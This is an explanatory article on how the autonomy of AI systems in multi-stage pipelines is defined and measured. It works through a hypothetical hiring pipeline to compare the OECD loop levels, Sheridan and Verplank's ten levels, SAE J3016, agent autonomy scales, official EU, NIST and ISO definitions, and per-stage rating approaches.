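# How to define and measure the autonomy of AI systems in multi-stage pipelines

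## What autonomy, pipeline and human review mean

The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which the system, as deployed, operates without human involvement. Companies, regulators and researchers usually report it with a short label. A system is "human-in-the-loop" when a person approves what it produces, and "fully autonomous" when nobody does. Such a label works well enough for a system with a single output, but most systems have several. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) describes the great majority of deployed AI systems as composites of linked models, which often perform several tasks before anything they produce affects the world. The same system can correctly be called human-reviewed or fully autonomous, depending on which output the label describes.

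### A hiring pipeline

A hypothetical company receives 1,000 applications for five posts. Software turns each application into a structured record and scores it. The 800 lowest-scoring applicants get an automatic rejection email. A recruiter reads the other 200 applications with the help of AI-written summaries and invites 20 people to interview. The interviewers hire five.

| Stage | Who does it | Cases | Output | Who examines the output |
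|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Software | 1,000 | A structured record of each application | Nobody |
| Scoring | Software | 1,000 | A score for each applicant | Nobody |
| Sorting | Software | 1,000 | 800 rejection emails; 200 applications passed on | Nobody for the 800; the recruiter for the 200 |
| Summarising | AI model | 200 | A short summary of each application | The recruiter |
| Shortlisting | Recruiter | 200 | 20 invitations, 180 rejections | The recruiter, who decides |
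| Interviewing and hiring | People | 20 | 5 offers, 15 rejections | The interviewers, who decide |

The company can truthfully advertise that people choose every hire, even though software rejected four in five applicants before anyone read their applications.

A *pipeline* is a sequence of stages, done by software or people, in which each stage's output feeds the next. A *stage* is one step with its own input and output. For example, the scoring stage takes in a parsed record and produces a number. The *boundary* marks the part of the pipeline that someone wants to classify, and it determines which output counts as final. If the boundary includes all six stages, the final output is a job offer, but if it includes only the first three, the final output for most applicants is a rejection email. There are several rival rules for drawing the boundary, and the company and the applicant disagree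 because they are using different ones without saying so.

*Human review* is a person's examination of an output, with the power to change or stop it. The recruiter reviews the summaries, because she reads them and can disregard them. A manager who looks through last month's rejection emails is not reviewing them, because it is too late to change or stop them. *Review coverage* is the share of a stated class of outputs that a person reviews, and it can differ greatly between classes. People considered all five successful applications before the offers went out, but they considered just under 20% of the rejections (195 of 995).

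The same arrangement appears in software built from AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code or using a website. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the code of ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for such agents. In two of them, one sub-agent consulted a person while the sub-agents that did the work ran without one, so a check for whether a human was present would find one in both applications.

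### Autonomy, capability and agency

Autonomy is easy to confuse with capability and agency. *Capability* is what a system can accomplish when allowed to try, whatever supervision it has in practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines *agency* as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, so a system with few tools has little agency. The paper defines *autonomy* as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

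They distinguish agency from autonomy with two example agents. One can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and does many calculations without supervision. The other has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback before continuing. The calculator agent has less agency than the other but more autonomy. Autonomy also differs from capability. An agent with excellent benchmark scores has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre agent can run alone on a small, well-defined task.

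In the hiring pipeline, the scorer would decide the outcome for 800 people by itself even if it were a crude keyword counter. The summariser might be a leading language model, far more capable than anything else the company runs, but its summaries have no effect until the recruiter reads them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang conclude that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can choose how often the system waits for a person without changing the model, the tools or the setting.

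Their definition needs care in a pipeline because the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, and that can be another AI. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. A medical agent that got the chatbot's approval for every step would then have low autonomy by this definition, although no person had seen any of those steps. If we count only human involvement, the exchange between the two agents is entirely autonomous.

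Many writers do not separate autonomy from capability. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) found that some define autonomy as the absence of human oversight, and others as the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it. They combine the two, defining autonomy as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments "without necessary human supervision". Because of the word "necessary", a system that could work unsupervised but has a person approving every step is highly autonomous by their definition and barely autonomous by Feng, McDonald and Zhang's. The latter definition is more useful for describing a deployed pipeline, since the 800 rejected applicants are affected by the supervision that exists, not by the supervision the software would need.

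Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" still has no standard definition. They treat autonomy as one of five dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent, alongside interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. They point out that OpenAI's definition stresses accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. A buyer can therefore infer little from the word "agent" about how often a person will review what a product does.

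### In, on and out of the loop

The loop terms describe where a person stands in relation to an act. The OECD matches them to four levels of "action autonomy", using a typology that came out of aviation research in the 1980s. What separates the levels is what has to happen before the system's output takes effect. The same scoring software could sit at any of the four, depending on how the company handles its 800 rejections:

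- *Human support* (no action autonomy): the system cannot act on its output, and a person uses it or ignores it. The software displays the scores, and the recruiter writes and sends any rejections.
- *Human in the loop* (low): the system acts if a person agrees. The software drafts each rejection and sends it once the recruiter has clicked to approve it.
- *Human on the loop* (medium): the system acts unless a person vetoes. The emails wait in a queue for a day, during which the recruiter can cancel any of them.
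- *Human out of the loop* (high): the system acts with no human involvement. The emails leave at once.

The scores could be identical in all four cases. In the company's setup, the rejection emails are at the highest level and the summaries are at the lowest.

These levels depend on whether the system needs a person's approval to act, must give a person time to veto the action, or can act without either. Gipiškis and colleagues use the same terms for something closer to how often people are involved. For them, a human in the loop influences most or all of the system's decisions throughout its operation, a human on the loop supervises but does not usually need to intervene, and a human is out of the loop if people never or only rarely monitor the system or intervene. The two definitions can classify the same system differently. If the recruiter has a day to cancel each email but hardly ever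 opens the queue, the OECD would place her on the loop and Gipiškis and colleagues would place her out of it.

The phrase also has an older use in machine learning, where it refers to people who label training data or correct a model's mistakes before it is deployed. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, an essay mostly about weapons, counts this as a fourth arrangement with the same name and argues that the phrase means little unless the loop and the person's authority in it are specified. The OECD's framework mixes the senses at one point. It classes a self-driving vehicle as autonomous because the vehicle needs no supervision to act, but classes its object recognition as not autonomous because that part relies on supervised learning, which is training on examples that people have labelled. By that reasoning, a hiring company whose scorer had learned from recruiters'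 past decisions could claim some human involvement in all 800 rejections.

The OECD's levels are also hard to apply to a pipeline, because each level describes one action and a pipeline performs several. In slides presenting the framework, the OECD (2022) gave credit-scoring systems a single level, medium, with a human on the loop. Suppose a bank's software declines some applicants outright and sends the rest to a loan officer, who can use or ignore the score. "Medium" would be too low for the automatic refusals and too high for the applications the officer decides.

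### Three official definitions

The European Union's AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define autonomy differently.

The AI Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. The system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which a recital explains as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with some capability to run without human intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) make this requirement very easy to meet. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. Under them, a system qualifies even if a person types in every input, provided it generates an output, such as a recommendation, that nobody controlled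 by hand or specified exactly. Only systems that work solely by full manual operation fail. Human review of the output does not affect the result, so the scorer and the summariser both pass, and the test cannot distinguish the 800 unread applications from the 200 that the recruiter reads. The degree of autonomy matters only later, when a provider works out what human oversight the system should have.

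NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), written for robots and other unmanned machines, calls a machine fully autonomous when it "accomplishes its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention" and adapts to conditions as it goes. A semi-autonomous machine runs by itself between interactions with people. Whether the hiring software is fully autonomous therefore depends on its mission. It completes the mission alone if the mission is to turn away the weakest 800 applicants, but falls far short if the mission is to fill five posts. NIST's wording at least makes the boundary explicit, since someone has to state the mission and its scope before the term applies. In other respects the vocabulary fits office software poorly, and NIST has only recently turned to AI agents, launching a standards initiative for them in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE,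 *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026).

Cihon and colleagues classify both the EU and NIST definitions as versions of "decision autonomy", the ability of a system to implement decisions without human oversight. This fits the NIST definition reasonably well but the AI Act's less well, because on the Commission's reading, a system that recommends decisions but does not implement them already has the autonomy the Act requires.

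ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) departs furthest from ordinary use, defining an autonomous system as one capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that merely functions without human intervention under specified conditions is *automated*, and one that operates under outside control or oversight is *heteronomous*. The AI Act describes AI systems as operating at varying levels of autonomy, whereas ISO/IEC describes them as operating at varying levels of automation. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the 800 rejection emails are only automated, because the software cannot move itself out of recruitment or change what it selects for. Gipiškis and colleagues cite this definition as an example of autonomy understood as absence of oversight, but it also requires that a system be able to change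 its own goal or domain of use, which is a much harder condition to meet.

bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, points out that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others in which people set the goal in advance. NIST's is one of these: its machines pursue goals that an operator or another system assigns to them. A robot that finishes its assigned mission unaided is fully autonomous in NIST's terms, and in ISO/IEC's terms it is automated. The disagreement looks likely to last, as ISO/IEC's draft amendment (2025) adds vocabulary for generative AI and leaves the definition of autonomy alone.

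### Who relies on the label

Regulators use autonomy to decide which systems a law covers and how closely to scrutinise them. The OECD intended its framework to help governments fit policy to particular applications and to provide a basis for risk assessment and AI incident reporting, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches framework for classifying AI systems*. Cihon and colleagues add that information about autonomy is also useful to the people who build and run the systems. An organisation that knows how autonomous its agent is can judge what decisions the agent might make, choose controls such as escalation to a person or a phased release, and settle in advance who is responsible for a mistake. Buyers need the same information to know how much checking their own staff must do. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from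 an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they did not know how far it would go.

A wrong label misdirects all of these people. Suppose the parser misreads the dates on a strong applicant's CV, and the resulting low score puts the applicant among the 800. If an investigator has been told that the process is human-reviewed, they will start with the recruiter, who never saw the application. A regulator told that it is fully autonomous may order the company to put a person in the loop, and the company can reply that it already has one.

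## Scales that give a whole system one level

An autonomy scale replaces labels such as "human-in-the-loop" with numbered levels, from a person doing everything to the system operating alone. Depending on the scale, the levels are based on how much say a person has over each decision, how much of the work the system does, or who takes over when the system fails. A software change could therefore raise a system's level on one scale but not on another. The top level can mean that the computer ignores people altogether on one scale, and that a car can drive itself wherever a human driver could on another.

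### Ten levels for a single decision

The first of these scales came from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) lists the ten in a later wording. The table below paraphrases that wording and applies it to a single rejection in the hiring pipeline.

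| Level | The computer's part | Rejecting one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The recruiter reads the application and decides |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | The software lists the options: reject, hold or pass on |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | The software leaves only "reject" and "hold" |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The software suggests rejection, and the recruiter writes the email if she agrees |
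| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The software sends a drafted rejection when she clicks |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The rejection leaves after a day unless she cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The rejection leaves at once, with a copy to her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The rejection leaves at once, and she can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer decides to | The rejection leaves at once, and she hears only of cases the software flags |
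| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The rejection leaves at once, and she hears nothing |

At Level 5 the system needs the recruiter's approval to send rejections, while at Level 6 it sends them unless she vetoes them. If she is ill for a week, no rejections go out at Level 5, but all 800 go out at Level 6. From Level 7 she cannot stop an email and can only learn about it afterwards. This no longer counts as human review, because a reviewer must be able to change or stop the output. The four highest levels differ only in how much she finds out. The OECD's loop terms cover roughly the same range in fewer steps. Levels 1 to 4 correspond to human support, Level 5 to human in the loop, Level 6 to human on the loop, and the higher levels to human out of the loop.

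The ten levels measure three different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer presents, Levels 5 and 6 in who makes the final decision, and the rest in whether the human is told what the computer did. The step from Level 3 to 4 therefore has little in common with the step from Level 6 to 7.

Researchers still use the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to programs that help people explore data, and found examples of only five of the ten levels. At the highest of these five, the software acts by itself and then informs the user. One program worked at more than one level because one module suggested a single next step while other parts offered a choice.

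### Who takes over from the car

The best-known scale today describes driving. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the standard J3016 in 2014. The latest revision listed on its website, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021), covers steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to events on it. The scale excludes choosing the destination and deciding when to travel, so even a car at the top level goes where someone tells it to.

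The levels also depend on the *fallback*, which is what has to happen when the system fails or reaches the edge of the conditions it was built for. SAE calls those conditions the *operational design domain*, and they can include road types, speeds, weather and geographical limits.

- *Level 0*: the driver does all the driving, although the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- *Level 1*: the system either steers or controls the speed, and the driver does the rest.
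- *Level 2*: the system does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- *Level 3*: the system does all the driving within its domain. A person need not supervise it, but must take over when it asks.
- *Level 4*: the system also handles its own failures, for example by pulling over, and nobody has to be ready to help. It still works only within its domain.
- *Level 5*: the system does the same on any road and in any conditions that a typical driver could manage.

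SAE's levels combine two separate questions, who drives and under what conditions, and SAE acknowledges that it did this "for simplicity". A full description of a system below Level 5 therefore has to give its domain as well as its level. Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks reached Level 4 decades ago, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal" because they name different divisions of labour, and a higher level does not imply a better or more sophisticated system. SAE also does not allow fractional levels such as 2.5.

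SAE assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the whole car, a distinction people overlook when they talk about "a Level 3 car". The same car might have cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automatic parking at Level 4. This is similar to rating each stage of a pipeline separately.

The level also reflects what the manufacturer intended, not what happens on the road. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still counts as the person who will take over. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a test driver watches it and intervenes. SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level, so the manufacturer has to assign one from its knowledge of the design. This makes J3016 a poor guide to autonomy as deployed, because the level doesn't show that the prototype operates under constant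 human supervision. SAE also avoids the word "autonomous". It would call a driving system "cooperative" instead if the system depends on communication or cooperation with outside parties, and it points out that even the most advanced systems obey their users' commands.

### Roles for the user and roles for the AI

Scales for AI agents have to cover work that, unlike driving, has no steering wheel and no obvious moment of takeover. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang rank agents on five levels according to the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same research agent, changing only that role.

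At L1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and carries out the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. At L2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the tasks with the agent, can edit their shared plan directly and can take over the agent's part at any time. At L3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work but asks the user for advice along the way, and the user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to edit its output or take over. At L4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs permission for an action with serious consequences. At L5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity logs and whose only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

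The user therefore goes from editing directly to sending messages, then to giving approvals, and finally to having only an off-switch. Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe L5 as fully autonomous, although an observer who reads the logs and can stop the agent is arguably still on the loop. They also warn against reading too much into a difference of one level. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money by itself and an L4 agent can do so once its user clicks to approve. A safety test that runs both without a user would rate the L4 agent as safer because it fails to earn money, yet in practice the two pose similar risks.

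These levels apply to individual agents. A system of only L1 agents would stall because each would wait for instructions, while a system of only L5 agents could be hard to steer or audit. Feng, McDonald and Zhang expect a mixture to work better, but a mixed system has no single level on their scale. They propose certifying the highest level at which each agent may run, using tests that record how much help it needs.

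Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead adapt SAE's levels to agents in general. Their levels run from A.0 to A.5 and rank how much a system can do without direction from its *principal*, usually the person or group it acts for. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal dictates. Like Gipiškis and colleagues, they define autonomy as a capacity, so an agent can rank high even if it has to ask before every step. They do not expect the autonomy level to describe an agent fully, so they also rate the agent's efficacy, the complexity of its goals and its generality, and combine the four ratings into a profile.

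Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to use such gradations to decide how much oversight an agent needs. They suggest that agents that only execute predefined workflows may need little, while those that act independently may need more rigorous checks. The hiring pipeline is a counterexample to the first suggestion. Its sorting software follows a fixed procedure, yet it rejects 800 people without anyone reading their applications.

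*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) names its levels after the AI's role. Above "no AI", the system is in turn a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. "Consultant" and "collaborator" also appear on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, but in the opposite order, because there they describe the human's role. An AI consultant does less than an AI collaborator because it gives advice only when asked, while a human consultant leaves more for the AI to do than a human collaborator does. A buyer who asks for an agent at "consultant level" could therefore receive either a system that offers advice or one that does the work and asks for advice.

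### Levels for data work and medicine

Researchers in particular fields have borrowed the driving scale and changed what it ranks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, propose six levels for AI systems that manage, prepare and analyse data. They complain that developers use the term "data agent" both for a program that answers one question at a time and for one that designs and runs a whole analysis. Their scale separates two jobs, orchestrating a pipeline and executing it. At L0 a human, H, does both:

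$$\pi_H(T, D, E) \to P, \qquad \epsilon_H(P, D, E) \to O$$

A person first turns a task T, the data D and the available software environment E into a pipeline P, then runs the pipeline to produce an output O. At L1 the AI answers queries, and people check and use the answers. At L2 the agent can use tools and adapt to the results, but only within a pipeline that people have arranged. At L3 the agent also designs the pipeline, under supervision. At L4 it works without supervision and looks for problems worth solving. An L5 agent would invent new methods.

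The survey presents J3016, SAE's driving automation standard, as a way to allocate responsibility and assess liability, and describes people at L4 as delegating full responsibility to the agent. But SAE notes that the roles its levels assign are technical, not legal. A company that moves its data agent from L3 to L4 therefore cannot rely on J3016 to conclude that it has passed on its liability for mistakes.

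*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a shorter scale for medical agents, with three levels. It draws on the levels used for driving and surgical robots. An *assisted* agent suggests findings or drafts reports, and a clinician confirms every decision. A *cooperative* agent divides up a task and uses tools by itself, but a clinician reviews its results before anyone acts on them. A *fully autonomous* agent would run a whole process, from checking the quality of a scan to scheduling the follow-up, and call on a person only in exceptional cases. The survey, which covers work up to June 2026, found no system that fully reaches this level.

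"Fully autonomous" therefore means something weaker in this scheme than in the others. An agent that runs a clinical process and turns to a doctor for exceptions would reach only L4 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, with the doctor as approver. L5 for data agents requires the agent to advance its field, which depends on ability rather than supervision, so a simple program could never reach it, even if nobody watched it.

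### The hiring pipeline on four scales

The table below gives ratings for the automatic rejections, the AI-written summaries and the whole hiring process. J3016 was written for driving, so it applies here only by analogy, with screening job applications in place of driving.

| Scale | The 800 rejections | The 200 summaries | The whole process | What the level depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | 8 | No close match | 3 | The person's say in a decision |
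| SAE's J3016 (0–5) | 4, if the software sets aside applications it cannot handle | 0 | No single level | Who does the task and who takes over |
| User roles (L1–L5) | L5, observer | L1, operator | About L2, collaborator | What the user does |
| Data agents (L0–L5) | L2 at most | L1 | L2 at most | Who arranges and supervises the pipeline |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same act by hiring software can be both Level 3 and Level 8. If the decision is whom to hire, the software narrows 1,000 applicants to 200 and people choose among them, which is Level 3. If the decision is whether to reject a particular applicant, the software decides and acts, and the company can look up the rejection email later, which is Level 8. The scale therefore works only once someone has specified the decision being rated. This ambiguity matters little when a computer narrows down routes for an undersea vehicle,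 because discarding a route does it no harm, but it matters more in hiring, where the discarded alternatives are people.

The user roles and the data-agent levels disagree about the rejections for another reason. The user roles depend only on whether people take part in each run, while the data-agent levels also depend on whether people set up the pipeline beforehand. Nobody takes part while the software rejects the 800 applicants, so the user is at most an observer and the user-role level is L5. But people arranged the stages and set the cut-off, and software that follows a human-designed pipeline cannot rise above L2 on the data-agent scale, even if nobody reads the emails it sends.

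Under J3016, the hiring software's level depends on what happens when something goes wrong. A Level 4 car that cannot continue brings itself to a safe stop. The equivalent for the hiring software would be to hold any application it could not parse and send no rejection. If it scores the garbled record anyway, it does the whole task but neither it nor a person handles the failure, and J3016 has no level for that case. J3016 levels also apply only to single features, so the hiring process as a whole would not get one.

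The scales agree most closely on the summaries, which rank at or near the bottom of any scale that covers them. J3016 excludes systems that only inform the driver, and Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe the options a computer offers, which a summary does not contain. But a summary can still sway the recruiter by leaving out an applicant's best qualification, and that omission would not change any of the four levels.

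### The case for one number

A single level is useful when everyone uses the same scale. SAE intends its levels to clarify the driver's role, settle which vehicles a law or standard covers, help write technical requirements, and save time in communication. Some US state laws have defined "autonomous" in terms that roughly match Level 3 and above. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), the standard first gave engineers a common terminology and later expanded to include the human roles in automated driving.

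Contracts could benefit in the same way. A hospital might require a supplier's agent to stay at the cooperative level, and both sides would know that a clinician must review the agent's results before anyone treats a patient. A long technical description could specify this too, but fewer people would read it. The level number works as a threshold because each level is a separate category with a stated division of labour. The number does not certify quality, and SAE warns against calling a feature unsafe or non-compliant merely because it does not meet a particular level's definition.

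Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to ranking systems on a single line from human control to automation, because this implies that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman traces this assumption from Sheridan and Verplank to SAE's levels, and cites Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

Shneiderman's alternative has two dimensions, automation and human control, and either can be high or low. A pacemaker has high automation and low human control because it must act faster than anyone could intervene. Playing the piano involves high human control and little automation, and a mousetrap has little of either. A surgical robot can have high levels of both, since its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for this last combination in complex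 and poorly understood tasks. His counterexample is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that the automatic flight-control system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

The objection holds for the hiring pipeline. Suppose the company adds a one-day delay during which the recruiter can cancel any rejection. She gains control, but the amount of automation stays the same because the software parses, scores and sorts exactly as before. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the process drops from Level 8 to Level 6, as if the company had automated less. The company might also let her adjust the scoring criteria and see who would fall below the cut-off before she starts the run. That would give her still more control, but the process would return to Level 8 if the emails then went out immediately.

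The criticism is less decisive against J3016. A person's control does fall in one respect as the SAE level rises, because a Level 3 system hands over as soon as the user asks, whereas a Level 4 or 5 system may delay. But SAE discourages the word "control" because it has many meanings, and a passenger who cannot steer still chooses where the car goes. The levels record who performs the driving and were never meant to record what Shneiderman asks for. Two dimensions describe the hiring software better than one, but they are harder to put in a rule. A company cannot comply with a requirement for "high human control" until someone specifies what the recruiter must be able to change, and at which stage.

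## Rating each stage and dimension separately

Separate ratings can show that software rejected 800 applicants while a recruiter chose among the other 200, which a single level cannot. Some researchers rate each function a system performs, such as gathering information or acting on it. Others rate different aspects of autonomy, such as how closely people watch a system and how often they have to step in. Anyone who needs one number, such as a regulator setting a threshold, has to combine the ratings. Depending on the rule they choose, the result can be anything from the lowest level to the highest.

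### Four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that automation can take over into four functions: collecting data (*information acquisition*), working out what the data mean (*information analysis*), choosing what to do (*decision and action selection*), and doing it (*action implementation*). Each function has its own continuum from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be at a different point on each.

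In this model, Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels rate only one function. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces the levels from the 2000 paper under a title that limits them to "decision and action selection". They don't measure how much of the work software did before that stage.

The table below rates the hiring pipeline on the four functions.

| Function | The 800 applicants rejected by software | The 200 applicants the recruiter reads |
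|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: software parses the application | Medium: software parses it, and the recruiter also reads the original |
| Information analysis | High: software scores it | Medium: software scores and summarises it, and the recruiter forms her own view |
| Decision selection | High: the cut-off settles the outcome | Low: the recruiter decides |
| Action implementation | High: the email leaves by itself | Low: the recruiter sends the invitation or rejection |

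The ratings for acquisition and analysis show changes that a decision scale would miss. Suppose the company stops giving the recruiter the original applications and shows her only the AI-written summaries. She still makes every decision about the 200, so the decision rating stays low. But the ratings for acquisition and analysis rise to high, because everything she knows about an applicant now comes through the software.

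The table needs two columns because functions are distinct from pipeline stages. The hiring process goes through all four functions when software sorts 1,000 applications, and again when the recruiter chooses among 200. Each decision needs its own rating, as on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Shneiderman accepts that the four functions refine the older levels, but objects that they still imply full automation is the goal. This is a fair warning about how people read such scales, but Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far, and some functions may not warrant any automation.

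### Do levels help designers?

Automation replaces some human work, but it also changes what people do and can give them the new task of coordinating with the machine. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore proposed judging a design mainly by how it affects its users' performance, and secondarily by its reliability and the consequences of bad decisions. To use the model this way, a designer has to predict how people will perform at each level of automation.

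Later researchers combined the function ratings into a *degree of automation*, which rises when software does more within one function or when automation extends to a later function. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments to study the effects of the degree of automation in routine operation and when the automation fails. According to slides from NASA, a higher degree brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails. For example, automatic rejections save the recruiter from reading 800 applications, but if the parser breaks, the rejection emails go out before she can notice.

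David Kaber, who had helped develop an earlier set of levels of automation, questioned how useful such levels are for design in the lead paper of a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber (2019) later summarised the argument in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, saying that designers need descriptions of how people respond to each level. SAE's Level 3, for example, specifies how driving is divided between the driver and the system, but a designer also needs to know how it affects the driver's workload, performance and situation awareness in normal and abnormal conditions. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists other criticisms from the special-issue paper, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.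 Kaber wanted to make the levels more detailed rather than abandon them.

Wickens (2017), a co-author of the four-function model, replied in the same issue with *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. According to Kaber, the model needed these changes because people's responses do not change smoothly from one level to the next.

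In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that refinement would be enough. They pointed out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments had used participants other than students. They looked at those four alongside their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators and found little evidence that the degree of automation predicts performance, workload or awareness in complex work. They also cited a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had written levels of automation into their policies. Several of these airlines concluded that the levels assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently and in different combinations.

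The airlines' experience seems to support rating each part separately. But Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that approach too, because it may describe each unique arrangement without producing any general predictions. This is a serious problem for cockpit designers, who have to know in advance how pilots will cope. It matters much less for classification, because a regulator who wants to know how 800 people came to be rejected needs only an accurate description of one arrangement.

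### Eleven tasks in one AI project

A recent AI project shows what separate ratings look like in practice. *ZGCM-1* (2026) is the technical report on a small open language model built at two Zhongguancun research institutes in China. The developers used AI agents throughout the work, from cleaning data to deploying the finished model. Nine core contributors then rated the agents' autonomy in 11 categories of task, giving 99 ratings on five levels:

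- *L1*: people direct and carry out the work, and AI helps with individual steps.
- *L2*: AI runs workflows that people have defined.
- *L3*: AI adapts and manages routine work, and people approve the consequential decisions.
- *L4*: AI plans, carries out and revises the work within objectives that people set.
- *L5*: AI also chooses the research objectives and coordinates work across stages.

The team then agreed on a level for each task, using the individual ratings as a guide. Five of the 11 tasks show the range:

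| Task | Ratings from the nine contributors | Level the team assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring | One L5, seven L4, one L3 | L4 |
| Deployment engineering | Eight L4, one L2 | L4 |
| Model evaluation | Seven L4, one L3, one L1 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | Six L4, two L2, one L1 | L3 |
| Model architecture design | One L3, six L2, two L1 | L2 |

The assigned levels ranged from L2 to L4, and the developers concluded that describing autonomy task by task was better than giving the whole workflow one level, which their data support. The 99 ratings average about 3.1, but rating the whole project L3 would overstate the autonomy in designing the model's architecture and understate it in deploying the model.

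These are self-ratings by people who worked on the project, and *ZGCM-1* presents them as judgements, not standardised measurements. The raters sometimes disagreed, with one contributor's ratings averaging 3.7 across the 11 tasks and another's averaging 2.2. For data acquisition, the team settled on L3, a level that none of the nine raters had chosen.

Some of the disagreement may arise because a single task can contain several kinds of work. For example, the project's in-house diagnostic test ran without people, with programs scoring 2,155 of its 2,503 questions and a language model scoring the other 348. But building the test required experts to settle disagreements, look for systematic errors and approve important changes. A contributor could reasonably rate model evaluation L4 if they were thinking of how the test was run, and much lower if they were thinking of how it was built. The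 report warns against treating autonomy in a narrow subtask as autonomy across the whole category.

### Who acts, and how predictably

Another approach is to separate the different properties that people call autonomy. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) uses two axes. One axis, *automation*, has five levels and ranks human involvement much as Sheridan and Verplank's scale does. At Level 1, the software only suggests options. At Level 2 it needs approval to act, at Level 3 a human can veto its actions, at Level 4 it acts and then informs someone, and at Level 5 it acts without telling anyone.

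Their other axis, *technical autonomy*, describes how hard it is for people to trace and predict what the software does. It depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the route from input to output impossible for a user or observer to trace?
- Can the same input lead to different outputs?
- Can the system learn from experience?
- Can it extend its original input, for example by getting data from other systems?

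A system with four "no" answers is at Level 1, like a simple calculator. Each higher level requires one more "yes", in the order of the list, so Level 5 requires all four.

Automation and technical autonomy are rated separately because a system can be high on one and low on the other. A self-driving car that needs no human intervention is at the top of the automation axis. Its technical autonomy is low if its programming is fixed, so that the same information always produces the same response, but high if it learns and exchanges data with other systems. In the hiring pipeline, a simple keyword counter that rejects 800 people without telling anyone scores 5 for automation and 1 for technical autonomy. The AI summariser comes closest to Level 1 for automation, since a person decides, but its technical autonomy is at least 3 if it is hard to trace and can summarise the same application in different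 ways.

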